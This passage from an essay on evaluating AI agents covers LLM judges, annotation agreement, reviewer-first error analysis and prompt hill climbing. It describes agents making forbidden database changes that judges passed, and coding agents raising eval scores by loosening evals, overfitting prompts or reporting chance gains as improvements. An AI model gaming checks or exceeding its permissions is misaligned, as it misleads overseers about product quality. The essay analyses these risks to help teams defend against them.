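*Do Automated Evals Work?*, a July 2026 post on Husain's blog, compared automated eval systems with 100 traces that people had annotated, according to Husain's summary. Human annotations can show what a tool misses, which a demonstration can't. But when a tool finds a real fault that the annotators overlooked, the finding looks like a false alarm until somebody rereads the trace. In his September review, Husain reported that other automatic approaches had missed some of the problems that Claude's plugin found.

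Atla's *What works (and what doesn’t) when automating error analysis* (2025) gives figures for the separate stages of error analysis. Atla makes evaluation tools, so it had an interest in showing that automation works. Its annotators reviewed about 50 failed traces from τ-bench, containing about 700 steps, and marked the steps where the agent went wrong. They agreed closely on where the errors were but hardly at all on how to classify them using a fixed list of error types.

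| What the annotators recorded | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Location of the error | 0.865 |
| Type of error, from a fixed list | 0.094 |
| Type of error, after sorting their written critiques by meaning | 0.759 |

The annotators often described the same fault in similar words but gave it different labels. This supports Husain and Shankar's advice to write free-form notes before making categories.

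Atla then had an LLM judge mark and explain errors in new traces. People agreed with 88.5% of the locations it marked but with only 64.3% of its explanations. The next step builds the failure categories from those explanations, so roughly a third of its input was wrong or at least doubtful. The 88.5% covers only the steps the judge marked, so it doesn't show how many errors the judge missed.

In a separate test, Atla gave a judge complete traces and asked whether the agent had failed. The judge caught 55% of the failures, and 72% when it was also given the step-by-step notes. Atla doesn't report how many successful traces the judge wrongly flagged, which matters because a judge that flagged every trace would catch 100% of the failures. Some of the failures the judge missed may also have been errors in τ-bench, since Kirgis and colleagues found faults in half of its airline tasks.

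Atla compared two ways to group the notes. The first put many notes into one prompt and asked a model for patterns. The second turned each note into an embedding, clustered the embeddings, and had a model describe each cluster. The first method produced vague patterns such as "inappropriate handoffs", while the second distinguished handoffs to a nonexistent agent from failures to hand off to a support agent. Atla rated 87.5% of the second method's patterns as specific, compared with 54.7% of the first's.

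An LLM judge with a recall of only 0.714 made those ratings, so they are approximate. A category can also be specific but wrong. For example, "Hands over to an agent that doesn't exist" would mislead developers if half the notes it was based on were mistaken.

If a team groups its notes from scratch every month, the new categories may not correspond to the old ones, and then nobody can tell whether a fault has become rarer. Atla uses the Hungarian algorithm to match old groups to new ones by how many notes they share. Suppose last month's "double booking" group had 20 notes, and 18 are now in group A and two in group B. The algorithm would normally match "double booking" to group A, so the team can keep counting double bookings. Atla shows an example of this matching but doesn't measure how often the matches are right.

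Despite all this automation, Atla still wants people to inspect traces. Its tools direct them to suspicious steps, which they can confirm or dismiss.

More recent evidence shows that LLM judges can still miss serious errors. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 episodes of the airline and retail tasks in τ²-bench and recorded every change the agents made to the database. In 11 episodes, an agent made a forbidden change. An LLM judge passed 10 or 11 of these episodes, even when it had the policy document. A stronger judge passed six. A simple rule that compared whether a change should have happened with whether one did caught all 11 without calling a model.

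Eleven cases are too few to estimate rates precisely. The stronger judge caught five, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 72%. The first judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time on repeated runs, which again shows that repeatability is weak evidence of accuracy.

The rule also has limits, because someone has to decide in advance whether each request should lead to a change, and such a simple check would pass an agent that cancelled the wrong order. But when an eval builder proposes a judge, the rule is a good reason to ask whether code could do the job.

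### Why the person reads first

In Husain and Shankar's process, a person first annotates at least 30 traces alone. An agent then suggests similar failures, which that person accepts or rejects.

The order matters because a suggestion can change what a reviewer notices. Suppose a caller asks whether an apartment allows large dogs. The assistant answers that pets are welcome, then asks twice whether to transfer the call. A reviewer who first sees the suggestion "asked for confirmation twice" may check that, accept it and move on. A reviewer who knows the building bans large dogs is more likely to notice the wrong answer if they read the call without a suggestion. The agent can't flag that mistake if the ban isn't in the trace.

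Husain and Shankar present no experiment comparing reviewers who read first with reviewers who start from suggestions. The MT-Bench study gives indirect evidence that suggestions influence reviewers. Raters who saw GPT-4's explanation were willing to change 34% of the votes on which they had disagreed with it. The first 30 notes also give the agent examples of what this reviewer considers a failure, which a general request to find problems would lack.

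The later accept-or-reject stage can bring some of the bias back. It also shows only the agent's false alarms, not its misses. If the reviewer accepts 16 of 20 suggested double bookings, 80% of the suggestions were right, but the agent could have missed many more. The reviewer can check for misses by reading a random sample of the traces the agent didn't flag. Even if 20 such traces contain no double bookings, the rate among the rest of a large collection could still be up to about 14%.

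In a recorded demonstration that *AI Evals* describes, Shankar had Claude Code group the traces and choose examples from each group. A command watched the annotation file, and whenever she added a label, the agent updated its list of failure modes and looked for either similar cases or different failures. Machine-learning researchers call it active learning when the labels so far determine which examples the person sees next. The search for different failures matters because an agent that looked only for similar cases would miss the same kinds of failure that the first 30 notes missed.

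Husain and Shankar also allow models to help with several later steps, as long as a person checks the work:

| Step | What a model can do | What it may get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping notes | Propose categories once a person has annotated 30 to 50 traces | Put "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" in one category, although they need different fixes |
| Assigning categories | Suggest which failure modes fit each note | File complaints about "lag" under general performance problems, so that nobody sees how common they are |
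| Looking for causes | Find patterns, such as more complaints at busy times | Miss a bug that occurs only when users paste data from Excel |

They want people to check every label used to test a judge. Otherwise the team would be measuring one model's agreement with another.

In *Evals Skills for Coding Agents*, Husain and Shankar (2026) turned this procedure into skills, which are written instructions that a coding agent can load. With one skill, the agent assesses the team's situation and chooses which other skill to use. If the team has unread traces, the agent builds a review page, picks a varied sample and organises the reviewer's notes. If the team already has evals, the agent audits them. Other skills are for writing judges, checking them against human labels or creating synthetic inputs.

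These skills differ from the plugin in Husain's trial mainly by building the review page before any eval. Husain and Shankar call the skills a starting point and say the audit will catch common problems but isn't a complete solution. They don't report comparing the skills with the plugin on the same traces.

Datadog, which sells monitoring software, offers something in between with Bits Evals, still in preview. It does a first round of error analysis and proposes test cases and evals, and the user chooses which to keep. It starts from traces flagged by existing evals or by end users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. That saves time on known problems, but it can miss faults that end users don't notice and no eval covers yet.

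### Improving an application against its eval

An agent can also use an eval to improve the product. Cline's *a practical guide to hill climbing* describes a loop for coding agents. The developer runs the agent on a fixed set of tasks, measures the score, changes one thing, such as a line of the prompt, and runs it again. The developer keeps the change if the score rises and undoes it if the score falls. The name comes from reaching the top of a hill by taking only upward steps.

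In Anthropic's workshop *Eval-driven agent development* (2026), developers write ten test cases for an unreliable agent, change its prompt and see how the score changes. This loop is simple enough to automate, but a higher score may be luck. If an agent has a 70% chance of passing each case, a second run of the same version will score higher than the first about 40% of the time.

Adding tests makes scores less noisy, but trying many prompt changes and keeping the best one makes a lucky score more likely. If a coding agent tries 20 prompt changes that have no effect, and runs each on 100 tests with an 80% chance of passing, the best run will typically score about 87%. The agent could report this as a seven-point improvement when it is only chance. If the winning version were run several more times, the new runs would average about 80%.

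Reruns don't reveal overfitting, though. An agent might fix a failed date test by adding that date to the prompt, and the test would then pass every time. The team therefore needs a second set of tests that the coding agent never sees, just as it needs held-out labels to check an LLM judge.

The agent's instructions also matter. Arize's *How We Used Evals (and an AI Agent)* describes an application that turned the company's recent tweets into a newsletter. The writing was good but the details were a mess, so the team told a coding agent to "run the evals, fix the issues, iterate". That instruction leaves open what the agent may change. If an eval fails newsletters with wrong dates, the agent could raise the score by correcting the dates, leaving them all out or loosening the eval, but only correcting them would give readers a better newsletter.

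*AI Evals* makes a similar point about tuning a judge. The instruction "Find all errors and keep improving" is too vague because it doesn't define an error or give the agent a way to measure improvement. For a judge, human labels provide that measure.

### When the judge changes too

If an agent revises both the application and its judge, the score can rise even though the product hasn't improved. Suppose the old version of a leasing assistant fails 20 of 100 calls. The judge catches 16 of these failures and wrongly flags four good calls, so it reports a pass rate of 80%. The agent then rewrites both. The new version also fails 20 of 100 calls, but the new judge catches only eight of the failures and wrongly flags two good calls, so the reported pass rate rises to 90%.

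Running the old judge on the new calls would show whether the product had improved. If it still reported 80%, the gain would probably have come from the change in the judge. It is simpler to change the product and the judge one at a time. The judge and its rubric stay fixed while the agent works on the product, and when the agent works on the judge, it uses a fixed set of human-labeled outputs that it can't edit. The judge can also become too strict. In Asgari and colleagues' experiment, Claude reviewed rubrics without labels and made them far too strict.

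A less obvious problem is that a fixed judge's true positive rate (TPR) can fall as the agent improves the application. Suppose the judge catches 16 of 20 failures in 100 calls and raises no false alarms. The agent then changes the application until the judge flags nothing. If those changes really fixed the 16 failures, the product is much better, but the four the judge missed remain. The judge's TPR has fallen from 80% on the old calls to zero on the new ones.

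Rogan-Gladen, one of the two corrections used for the citation checker, would fail here. With no flags and no false alarms, it gives a failure rate of 0% when the true rate is 4%, because the optimisation has removed exactly the failures that gave the judge its good TPR. Prediction-powered inference with the old labels would give the correct 4% by adding back the four points by which the judge undercounted on the old calls. This would be correct only because the number of missed failures hasn't changed.

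The coding agent may even add failures that the judge misses. Im's first judge passed nearly every forbidden database change, so an agent that relied on its scores would have had little reason to reject a prompt that caused more of them. A separate code check on the database would catch these changes, as long as the agent couldn't edit the check.

After the agent finishes, the team needs new human labels for faults that code can't detect. If 4% of calls still fail, a random sample of 100 has a 98% chance of containing at least one failure. The reviewer should read these calls without seeing the judge's verdicts and look for new faults as well as old ones. *AI Evals* warns that an optimiser can improve a product's performance on known failures but can't discover new ones.
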